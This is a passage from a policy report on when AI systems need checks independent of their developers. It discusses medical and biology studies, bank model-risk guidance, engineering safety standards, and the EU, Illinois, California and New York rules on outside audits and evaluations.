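Computer-based studies give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on written and coding tasks in biology. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. The laboratory work tested whether people could carry out procedures by hand, keep cells free of contamination and notice when the AI was wrong. As with the sepsis model, the difference in results may come more from what the researchers measured than from who measured it.

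The laboratory trial was only partly independent of the AI developers, which stand to gain from a finding of little effect because they sell the models. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial with a co-author from the evaluator METR. Funding came from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with design and operations. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

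However, Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the design. The team registered the main outcome before the participants began, and an independent statistician assigned people to the groups. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study ended, because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. These precautions make it hard for a funder to bias the result, although they can't show whether the funders' advice led the team to ask an easier question.

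### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft's latest medical study is developer evidence that outsiders have not yet had time to examine. The paper, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, describes MAI-DxO, a system that makes several AI agents work like a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft built both the system and the benchmark used to test it, SDBench, which turns written medical cases into exercises of this kind.

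Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians. Park's Korean article *Better Than a Doctor* (2026) reports that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials solved 22% of them.

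These differences are large, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. However, the physicians were generalists who worked alone. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*, points out that such cases normally go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft left out of the comparison. The study therefore doesn't show whether the system would outperform the doctors who would treat these patients in a hospital.

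It is also unclear how much of the result comes from Microsoft's own work. The company tried the system with AI models from several developers, and the best scores came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Sizov, the data in Microsoft's own study suggest that much of the improvement comes from stronger underlying models and that Microsoft's panel adds a further gain.

News reports from the two days after publication mention no outside team repeating the test, which is unsurprising so soon. Park reports that Microsoft plans to give researchers its test code and its method for estimating costs, so other teams should be able to check the scores. But if they use the same cases and scoring rules, they will mainly find out whether Microsoft ran its test correctly. A more demanding check would use new cases that no model could have read in training and would include specialists among the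 doctors.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also didn't show whether patients would recover sooner or more often. Microsoft has arranged a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study will involve real patients at the hospital instead of written cases, but Microsoft will still be a partner in the testing.

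## When are the consequences serious enough to require a separate check?

Few systems get the outside scrutiny that Epic's sepsis model got, and most don't need it. A separate check costs money, takes up skilled people's time and usually delays the launch, so it makes sense when an error the developers missed could do enough damage to justify the expense and delay. Bank supervisors and safety engineers have both built scales for judging this.

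### What makes an error serious

The damage from an error depends on how badly it harms each person and how many people it affects. A wrong drug dose can kill one patient. A small overcharge does little harm to one customer, but a million customers may lose a lot in total.

Some losses are also permanent. A bank can refund an overcharge with interest, but it can't return a house that it has repossessed and sold. When mistakes are easy to reverse, the developer can release the system, watch for trouble and repair the damage, but someone has to find hard-to-reverse mistakes before the launch.

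An error that nobody notices keeps doing damage. A pricing error that costs a bank $20,000 a week will cost $40,000 if the bank finds it after two weeks, and about $2.1 million if the bank finds it after two years. Users notice immediately when a program crashes, but faults in a loan model may not appear until borrowers default years later. Some never appear, because the bank has no repayment records for the applicants it turned away.

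Autonomy matters because a person who reviews each output may catch an error before it takes effect. Epic's model alerts staff, who then decide on treatment. A system that ordered antibiotics itself would remove that safeguard. But human review protects people only if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree, so staff who approve hundreds of outputs an hour add little protection.

People harmed by a system can also expose its errors, if they know what it decided and can get someone to review the decision. An applicant who learns that a bank recorded the wrong income can correct it, and the complaint may lead the bank to a fault that affects others. If the bank refuses an application without giving a reason, the applicant can't correct the error or alert the bank to it.

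When many organizations use the same model, one flaw can affect them all. Suppose 100 banks each build their own loan model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. About five banks will probably have a flawed model, and the applicants they wrongly reject can go elsewhere. If all 100 banks buy the same model, there is a 5% chance that they all have the flaw and a 95% chance that none do. The expected number of banks with a flawed model is still five, but an applicant whom the shared model wrongly rejects may be rejected by all 100. But the banks can also share one thorough examination of the model, at a much lower cost to each. They would still need to test the model on their own customers, since Epic's model performed very differently from one hospital to another.

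### How banks decide which models matter

SR 26-2, the American guidance of April 2026, bases a model's materiality on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for. The Federal Reserve generally considers models riskier if they help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks.

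A model can be material because of its exposure or its purpose. One that ranks applicants for $2 billion in loans has a large exposure, while one that covers few loans may still be material because the bank uses it to meet a regulatory requirement. The guidance contains no formula or dollar threshold, so each bank has to decide which of its models are material. A bank may only need to identify the models it considers immaterial, monitor their performance and watch for conditions that would make them material. Material models warrant more comprehensive and rigorous oversight.

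The chance that a model is wrong is part of what the Federal Reserve calls inherent risk, not materiality. Inherent risk rises with the model's complexity and the number of assumptions behind it, among other things. Banks are also supposed to consider the combined risk of models that share assumptions, data or methods, which covers part of the problem of reuse.

American supervisors judge consequences mainly by their effect on the bank. They define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and exposure as a model's importance to the bank's decisions. A model that wrongly rejects several thousand applicants may cost the bank little, so its exposure could look small even though the applicants lose a great deal.

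Banks in Singapore used a broader measure and linked it directly to independent validation. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and published the practices it considered good in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). Most of these banks rated their AI on impact, complexity and reliance. Impact included effects on the bank, its customers and other people. Reliance covered how much autonomy the AI had and whether people checked its work.

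One bank required independent validation for all its AI and adjusted the depth to each system's rating. Most other banks required it only for AI with higher ratings and used peer review for the rest, usually by a different development team in the same unit or reporting line. Such reviewers can catch coding errors or question strange assumptions, but they answer to the same managers as the developers. The Monetary Authority thought that even peer review allowed some challenge. It didn't report how many errors each approach caught, so we can't tell from its review whether the banks that relied on peer review missed more errors than the bank that validated everything.

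The authority issued guidelines for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026 and expects firms to apply them in proportion to risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists generative AI and AI agents among the systems the guidelines cover. SR 26-2 excludes both. The parts on oversight take effect in October 2027, and the parts on controls over an AI system's life cycle take effect a year later.

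During the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, objected to using complexity as a main factor in the ratings. It argued that a simple model may be high-risk if it materially affects clients, while a complex internal tool may be low-risk. ASIFMA's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument is good. Complexity makes a flaw more likely and harder to find, but it doesn't make the flaw more harmful. If a bank adds up points for impact, complexity and reliance, a complex tool that can't hurt anyone may score higher than a simple formula that decides who gets a mortgage. Multiplying the chance of a flaw by the harm it would do avoids this.

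### How safety standards set the degree of independence

Safety engineers also use the consequences of failure to decide how independent the checker should be of the developers. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how reliably it has to work. An independent assessor then judges whether the system is safe enough. The table shows who may act as the assessor under the 2010 edition, according to *Functional Safety Assessments* by Yokogawa, which sells these assessments.

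| Safety integrity level | Who may assess the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person, but preferably an independent department |
| 3 | An independent department, but preferably an independent organisation |
| 4 | Only an independent organisation |

An independent person may be a close colleague of the developers, as long as they have no part in the work being assessed and no direct responsibility for it. An independent organisation needs separate management and resources. It can still be in house, however, and Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, notes that some companies have such an organisation.

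Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, adapted an earlier edition of the standard for computer-controlled mining machines. They defined three levels by the injury a failure might cause: one that needs non-emergency treatment at SIL 1, a serious one that needs emergency treatment at SIL 2, and a life-threatening one at SIL 3. They highly recommended an independent person at SIL 1, but advised against relying on one at SIL 3, where they wanted an independent department or a third party. They also suggested considering other factors, such as a complex or novel design and a lack of experience with similar systems. These affect the chance of a flaw, so the mining scale is not based only on consequences.

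Aircraft software follows a standard called DO-178C. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts it as a way to meet the European Union's certification rules. Engineers assign software to one of five levels according to what its failure could do to the aircraft, and each level has a set of objectives to meet. For some objectives, the person who checks the work must be someone other than the person who did it. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software, gives these counts for the top three levels:

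| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |

Other published counts of the objectives that require independence are slightly lower, but they fall just as steeply from level A to level C. The total number of objectives drops by only 13% between those levels, while the number that require independence drops by about three-quarters. Level C software therefore still needs most of the same checks, but its developers can do far more of them on their own work.

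IEEE 1012, a general engineering standard for verification and validation, defines four integrity levels based on the severity and likelihood of a failure. The levels mainly determine how much checking a system gets, with more verification and validation tasks at higher levels. The standard covers the independence of the checkers separately.

According to Sammarco and Fries, safety standards draw on expertise and on lessons from deaths, injuries and near misses. The scales are therefore good evidence of what experienced engineers consider prudent, but we can't tell from them how many accidents a company would prevent by replacing an independent person with an independent department.

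### A simple rule

A developer without a ready-made scale can compare the expected benefit of a check with its cost. A separate check is worth paying for if

p × q × L > C

where *p* is the chance that a serious flaw has survived the developer's own tests, *q* is the chance that the challenger finds the flaw and someone fixes it in time, *L* is the loss the flaw would otherwise cause, and *C* is the cost of the check, including the cost of delay.

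In two invented examples, a company has built a program that sorts incoming documents into folders, and a bank has built a credit model that decides which applicants get loans.

| | Document sorter | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a serious flaw has survived (*p*) | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a check leads to a repair (*q*) | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from the flaw (*L*) | $20,000 | $30 million |
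| Expected benefit of the check (*p × q × L*) | $1,000 | $750,000 |
| Cost of the check (*C*) | $50,000 | $150,000 |

The document sorter is twice as likely as the credit model to have a serious flaw, but checking it would cost 50 times as much as the company could expect to save. Checking the credit model would save five times what the check costs.

A long delay can make a check cost more than it saves. Suppose the $150,000 cost of checking the credit model consists of $90,000 in fees and a two-week delay at $30,000 a week. If the check delayed the launch by more than 22 weeks, it would cost more than the $750,000 it was expected to save. Delay can also hurt the people a system would help, such as patients whose sepsis it would have caught sooner. When a bank urgently needs a model, SR 26-2 allows the bank to start using it before validation is complete, with precautions such as limits on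 its use or closer monitoring. This reduces the delay, but the bank runs some risk in the meantime.

*q* matters as much as the other values. If the challenger sees only a summary of the credit model's test results and has a 5% chance of getting a flaw fixed, the expected benefit falls to $75,000, and the $150,000 check is no longer worth buying. It may be better to give the challenger more access.

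### Problems with the rule

Developers usually don't know how likely it is that a serious flaw remains after their tests. They also can't estimate this well, because a team that never considered that applicants might be coached, for example, will leave that risk out of its estimate.

However, the developer often only needs to know whether *p* is above C ÷ (q × L), the level at which the check pays for itself. For the credit model, the bank only has to decide whether the chance of a serious flaw is above or below 1%. For the document sorter, the company would lose money on the check even if a flaw were certain to exist and the challenger were certain to find it, because it would spend $50,000 to save $20,000.

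It is hard to show that *p* is below 1%. Suppose a bank has thoroughly checked 20 similar models and found no serious flaws. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate of serious flaws could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean results, from checks that find nearly every serious flaw. A short record of success is therefore a weak reason to skip a check when the possible loss is large.

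A more serious problem is that the developer may not bear the loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the credit model's flaw is that it wrongly rejects 10,000 reliable applicants. Each applicant loses $2,000 by borrowing elsewhere on worse terms, and the bank loses $200 in profit on each. The bank's own loss is $2 million, so it values the check at $50,000 and skips it. The total loss is $22 million, which makes the check worth $550,000. Skipping the check makes financial sense for the bank but not for everyone affected, which is one reason governments don't leave every decision about separate checks to developers. Very large losses create a similar problem, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a system could cause $1 billion in damage and its developer is worth $10 million, the developer has little financial reason to care about the other $990 million.

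The rule also treats a small chance of a disaster the same as a large chance of a minor loss if probability times loss is equal. Most people don't consider the two equivalent, especially when lives are at stake. Aviation instead limits how often the worst failures may happen. Rapita Systems gives the limit for catastrophic failures as one in a billion, which engineers measure per flight hour.

Finally, a check may not be the best use of the money. Suppose the bank could monitor the credit model closely enough to stop a flaw after $3 million in losses instead of $30 million. The check would then save an expected $75,000, half its cost. But monitoring works this well only if errors show up early, and loan defaults often don't. The bank could also pay for more developer testing, but that does little about flaws that come from the developers' own assumptions.

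### When developer testing is enough

Developer testing is enough when even a serious mistake would cost less than a separate check, counting the losses of everyone affected. This is most likely when users notice errors quickly and can easily fix them. For example, if an AI system files a letter in the wrong folder, the clerk who finds it can move it to the right one and perhaps report the problem.

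The developer still has to test such a system properly. Most of the Singapore banks applied baseline standards to all their AI, whatever its rating, and added requirements for the riskier systems. A peer review is a sensible compromise when the stakes are modest but not trivial, because it takes far fewer resources than full validation.

When a development team rates its own system as low-stakes, someone outside the team should confirm the rating, because a team that wants to launch soon has a reason to understate the stakes. Sammarco and Fries had the independent assessor review the safety level that the developer declared, preferably early on, since a wrong level could mean expensive rework later. Checking a rating takes far less time than checking a system, so a company can do it even for systems that turn out to need no further checks.

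Developers often say that their system needs less scrutiny because it only advises people. This is a good argument if those people regularly overrule the system when it is wrong. The developer can test this by including known errors in a trial and counting how many of them people catch.

### What change in use should reopen the question

A decision to rely on developer testing applies only to the use it was made for. Suppose the company with the document sorter starts using it to close loan applications that seem to lack a document. The program is unchanged, but an applicant can now lose a loan because of a mistake, and the possible loss rises from $20,000 to, say, $5 million. The expected benefit of a check rises to $250,000, well above its cost of $50,000.

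With the same probabilities, a check of the sorter pays for itself once the possible loss passes $1 million. If the company decides against a check, it can record this figure so that later managers know when to reconsider. Wider use of the sorter might be enough to push the loss past that point. If 60 departments adopt it and a shared flaw would cost each of them $20,000, the total loss would be $1.2 million, even though no single department would lose enough to worry about.

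Greater autonomy should also prompt a fresh decision on whether a separate check is needed, for example if a bank stops having staff review the credit model's rejections. Using the system for a new group of people or in a new place should do the same. The Monetary Authority warned that banks shouldn't automatically treat AI approved for one country as approved for another, because the data and assumptions may differ. Sammarco and Fries applied this principle even more narrowly, by assessing a particular make and model of mining machine for use at a particular mine. An assessor could reuse earlier results, but had to examine the effect of any changes.

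Larger changes to the system itself need a more thorough check. According to the Singapore review, a new model design or training technique may need an in-depth revalidation, while retraining on more recent data may only need a check that performance has held up. Some banks let fraud detection models update themselves because criminals keep changing their methods. Those banks monitored the results more strictly and limited automatic changes, for instance by allowing retraining on new data but no changes to the model's design.

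A system can become riskier when conditions around it change, even if nobody modifies it. A recession, for example, can make a credit model much riskier. For this reason, Sammarco and Fries highly recommended a new assessment every year for machines at SIL 2 and SIL 3.

Often no single party knows about all the changes. A software vendor may update an AI product without telling its customers because it considers the update minor, and some of the Singapore banks added contract terms that require notice of updates. A mine may likewise change its operating procedures or remove another protective device without telling the machine's manufacturer, which then has no reason to reconsider whether its tests are still enough.

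## Which laws and official rules require a separate check?

Most laws and official rules on AI let developers check their own systems. Illinois will require outside audits of the largest AI companies from 2028, and the European Union will require an outside body to assess some biometric systems and many products that contain AI. Other rules call for a reviewer inside the same organisation, apply only to companies that volunteer, or make developers publish what they do. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

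| Rule | Trigger | Who checks | What they check | Binding? | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most listed uses | High-risk use, such as lending or hiring | The maker | Its own quality system and technical documents | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, biometrics | High-risk biometric use | A notified body, unless the maker fully applies recognised standards | The same, with power to run tests | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
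| EU AI Act, products | AI as a safety part of a regulated product | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | The product, including its AI | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | General-purpose model with systemic risk | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | The model's risks | Only for signatories | August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | An independent third party, every year | Compliance with the law | Yes | 1 January 2028 for the audit |
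| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Nobody outside | Nothing, but the developer must publish its approach | Yes | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | Nobody outside | Nothing, but the developer must publish its approach | Yes | 1 January 2027 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI in a federal agency | A reviewer inside the agency | The agency's impact assessment | Yes, with waivers | April 2026 |
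| SR 26-2 | Material models, mainly at large US banks | People independent enough to be objective | The model's design and results | No | April 2026 |
| Singapore's guidelines | AI at any financial institution | Independent validators for higher-risk AI, in the 2025 draft | The AI system | Supervisory expectation | October 2027 and October 2028 |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as deciding who gets a loan, or because it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates. Article 43 specifies who carries out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements.

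For nearly all the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, the maker alone checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A bank that built a loan model would check its quality management system and technical documents against those requirements, and confirm that it developed the model as the documents describe. It would then sign a declaration of conformity. The procedure doesn't require the people who check the model to be different from the people who built it, so EU law doesn't require independent challenge of the loan model, even though it counts the model as high-risk.

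Biometric systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd or infer emotions, are the exception among the listed uses. Their makers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards the EU recognises as a way to meet the law) or the specifications the European Commission issues in place of those standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority does this instead.

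A notified body can examine the training and test data, and it must run suitable tests itself if the maker's tests don't satisfy it. It may look inside the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

For AI in products, the law covering the product determines whether a separate check is needed. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients usually needs assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body, so a sepsis model like Epic's would probably get one in Europe. Some other product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The EU confirmed in 2026 that manufacturers keep this choice when their products contain high-risk AI.

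None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in products, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, and explains that companies needed standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect.

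Under certain conditions, the amendment also lets notified bodies that already work under product laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the rules for products apply. This arrangement will help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but bodies that want to continue afterwards will apparently need a designation under the AI Act.

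Makers also have some influence over whether their system counts as high-risk under the Act. A maker that concludes that a system on the list poses no significant risk can record its reasons, register the system and sell it without a conformity assessment. Authorities may ask for the reasons, but nobody outside has to approve them before launch. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, so a bank couldn't use it for the loan model.

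### The EU code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it but may test it internally.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, requires more. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). This is the clearest requirement in these rules for outsiders to test an AI model's safety.

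There are two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe in that respect as an earlier model that the developer knows well and whose risks were acceptable. It can also go ahead without them if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

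Both exceptions are sensible in principle, because outsiders would learn little from retesting a minor update and a developer can't hire evaluators if there are none. But the developer decides whether each exception applies, and for the first it relies largely on its own tests. If those tests miss a new danger, the developer may wrongly conclude that the model is safe enough to need no outside evaluation. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can question that judgement because signatories have to explain it in their reports to the office.

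A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act, but it can show compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes Appendix 3.5. The legal duties the Code covers have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

### Illinois, California and New York

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later. It covers frontier model developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. The law can apply to a developer even if only part of its activity takes place in Illinois, according to Freeman Mathis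 & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Each year they must also "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section of the law that contains this duty (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). The law sets requirements for the auditor's access, for reports and records, and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

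Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. Such companies may worry more about a bad audit that customers and journalists can read than about the fine.

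California and New York use similar definitions and thresholds but don't require an audit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can say so and still comply. New York's amended RAISE Act takes the same approach. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts both laws' reliance on disclosure with the independent verification in Illinois.

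California's legislature had passed a bill with annual outside audits two years earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, SB 1047, in September 2024.

### An audit of compliance and a test of safety

DLA Piper (July 2026) described SB 315 as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The law's wording is narrower. It requires an audit of whether the developer complied, and a developer can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

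Suppose a company's framework promises to test each new model with 500 questions about biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60% correctly. A new model scores 55%, so the company releases it without the safeguards. An auditor would check whether the company asked all 500 questions, scored the answers correctly and followed its rule, and the company would pass. Suppose outside testers then let the model search the internet and work through each question in steps, as a real user might, and it scores 75%. The company kept its promise, but its test underestimated what the model could do.

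A company with a safe model can also fail an audit, for instance by publishing a required report three weeks late. Auditing differs from safety testing much as verification differs from validation. An auditor checks the company's conduct against written requirements, while a safety tester tries to find out whether the system could cause harm, including in ways the requirements don't mention.

An auditor with access to a company's records and staff can still find problems that a tester who can only send questions to the model can't see. For example, the company may have failed to keep its test cases sealed, run more tests than it reported or left its security controls switched off.

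The value of an audit also depends on how precise the developer's promises are. Charnock and colleagues collect three companies' promises about outside testing from their safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". An auditor would struggle to show that a company had broken any of these promises. If audits carry penalties, developers may have a reason to make their other commitments equally vague.

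The Illinois law partly limits this by listing subjects that a framework must cover, so an auditor can object if one is missing. But a compliance audit doesn't require the auditor to ask whether 60% was the right limit. Appendix 3.5 of the EU code comes closer to addressing that question because outside evaluators examine the model itself, but they may not learn whether the company follows its procedures between releases. A developer that signed the code and falls under the Illinois law will face both kinds of check, unless it uses one of the code's exceptions.

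### Rules for government agencies and banks

US federal agencies have to review some of their own AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a public benefit.

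Before using such a system, the agency must test it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Someone inside the agency who wasn't directly involved in developing the system must review that assessment. The reviewer may still answer to the same senior officials as the developers. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work, but must give written reasons and report the waiver to the budget office.

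The trigger for a separate check in M-25-21 concerns the people a decision affects, while the trigger in SR 26-2, the guidance for American banks, is mainly a model's importance to the bank. The bank guidance also has much less legal force. The FDIC (2026), which issued it together with the Federal Reserve and the OCC, states that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies can still act under their general powers if poor modelling makes a bank unsafe.

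The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which leaves out simple fixed rules. A bank's rule that automatically rejects everyone who earns less than a set amount probably falls outside the guidance, although it could turn away as many good applicants as a flawed statistical model.

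The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies said in April 2026 that they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of both "in the near future". Such a request asks banks and the public for comments and creates no duties.

Singapore's October 2026 guidelines cover these newer systems. The November 2025 draft called for independent validation of higher-risk uses such as credit decisions, according to BABL AI's *MAS Unveils Draft AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*. BABL AI sells audits of AI systems, so it would gain from such a requirement. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists evaluation and testing among the draft's controls over an AI system's life cycle.

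The draft proposed a 12-month transition, but the final version gives firms two years to introduce these controls. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

A firm that departs from an MAS guideline doesn't commit an offence, but MAS can take the departure into account when judging how risky the firm is, which may lead to closer supervision. Singapore's banks therefore have a stronger reason to follow MAS guidelines than American banks have to follow SR 26-2, although neither is law.

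### Is self-assessment good enough?

The EU AI Act lets most makers assess themselves. According to its preamble, professional certifiers know product safety well, but other AI systems pose different risks, so the Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase".

A shortage of assessors can stop good products from reaching people who need them. In 2023 the EU had to postpone the deadline for certifying many existing medical devices under its new rules from 2024 to 2027 or 2028, largely because notified bodies couldn't handle all the applications. The same could happen with AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) says that delays in standards and in national arrangements for conformity assessment had already made compliance harder than expected.

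Self-assessment is also faster, which matters for software that changes often. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification. If a notified body took three months each time, a company that made such a change every two months would fall further behind with each one. The Act reduces this problem for systems that keep learning after release, because changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

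Small firms would find outside checks hardest to afford. A hypothetical $1 million audit would take 0.2% of a year's revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 20% at one that earns $5 million. Staff time adds to the cost. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that letting outsiders work inside an AI company may slow or displace other work and expose trade secrets. They suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden.

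The argument about small firms is a good reason to exempt or subsidise them, but not to let a company with billions in revenue assess its own hiring software. Illinois addresses the cost with a revenue threshold, but this also exempts a developer with $400 million in revenue from the audit, even if its model is just as dangerous as a larger rival's.

The shortage of assessors is partly a result of the law, because few people will train for the work or set up a firm until someone has to hire them. Illinois left almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start of the audit duty, which gives auditors some time to prepare. But the medical device rules had a transition of several years, and there were still too few notified bodies. It would be safer to require checks first for the systems that could do the most harm and add others as capacity grows.

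Supporters of self-assessment can also point out that EU makers remain accountable. Authorities can demand their documents after launch, order them to correct or withdraw a system, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. These powers should deter careless makers but do less about honest mistakes, because a maker can't correct a flaw it doesn't know about. Authorities are also unlikely to investigate until someone complains, and rejected loan applicants, for example, may never learn that a model was wrong about them.

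Article 43 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to require checks by notified bodies for the other listed uses, including lending and hiring, without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

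## How independent must the challenger be?

A challenger has to be willing to report flaws and able to notice them. Independence rules mostly protect willingness, by specifying who may employ or pay the challenger. But even a disinterested outsider can miss the same flaws as the developer if both rely on the same data and methods. A challenger therefore needs both independence of interest (it has nothing to gain from a favourable result) and independence of error (the flaws the developer missed are no harder for it to find than other flaws).

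### Staff, decisions and money

IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technical independence means using people who did not help develop the software and who work out for themselves what problem it should solve (IEEE, 2005). They need their own test tools, or must check any they share with the developer, because a faulty shared tool could hide an error from both. Managerial independence means a separate organisation chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developer's approval. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control the checkers' budget, and so can't spend it on something else when the project runs late.

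The current edition is IEEE (2025). *SWE-141*, a page in NASA's software handbook, uses the same three categories and states that NASA funds and manages independent checks separately from the project under review.

A checker can have one kind of independence without the others. In 1993 the National Research Council found that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, not the space shuttle programme, so it was managerially independent. But the programme partly funded the office's checks, so it wasn't financially independent.

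IEEE rates five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the project's main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
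| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the team and mainly checking that it follows procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The "embedded" assessors now working at some AI companies are a different arrangement, because they come from outside organisations.

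An outside firm that an AI developer hires doesn't fit neatly into any row. It may have full technical independence, but it has little of the other two kinds if the developer sets the scope, deadline and budget.

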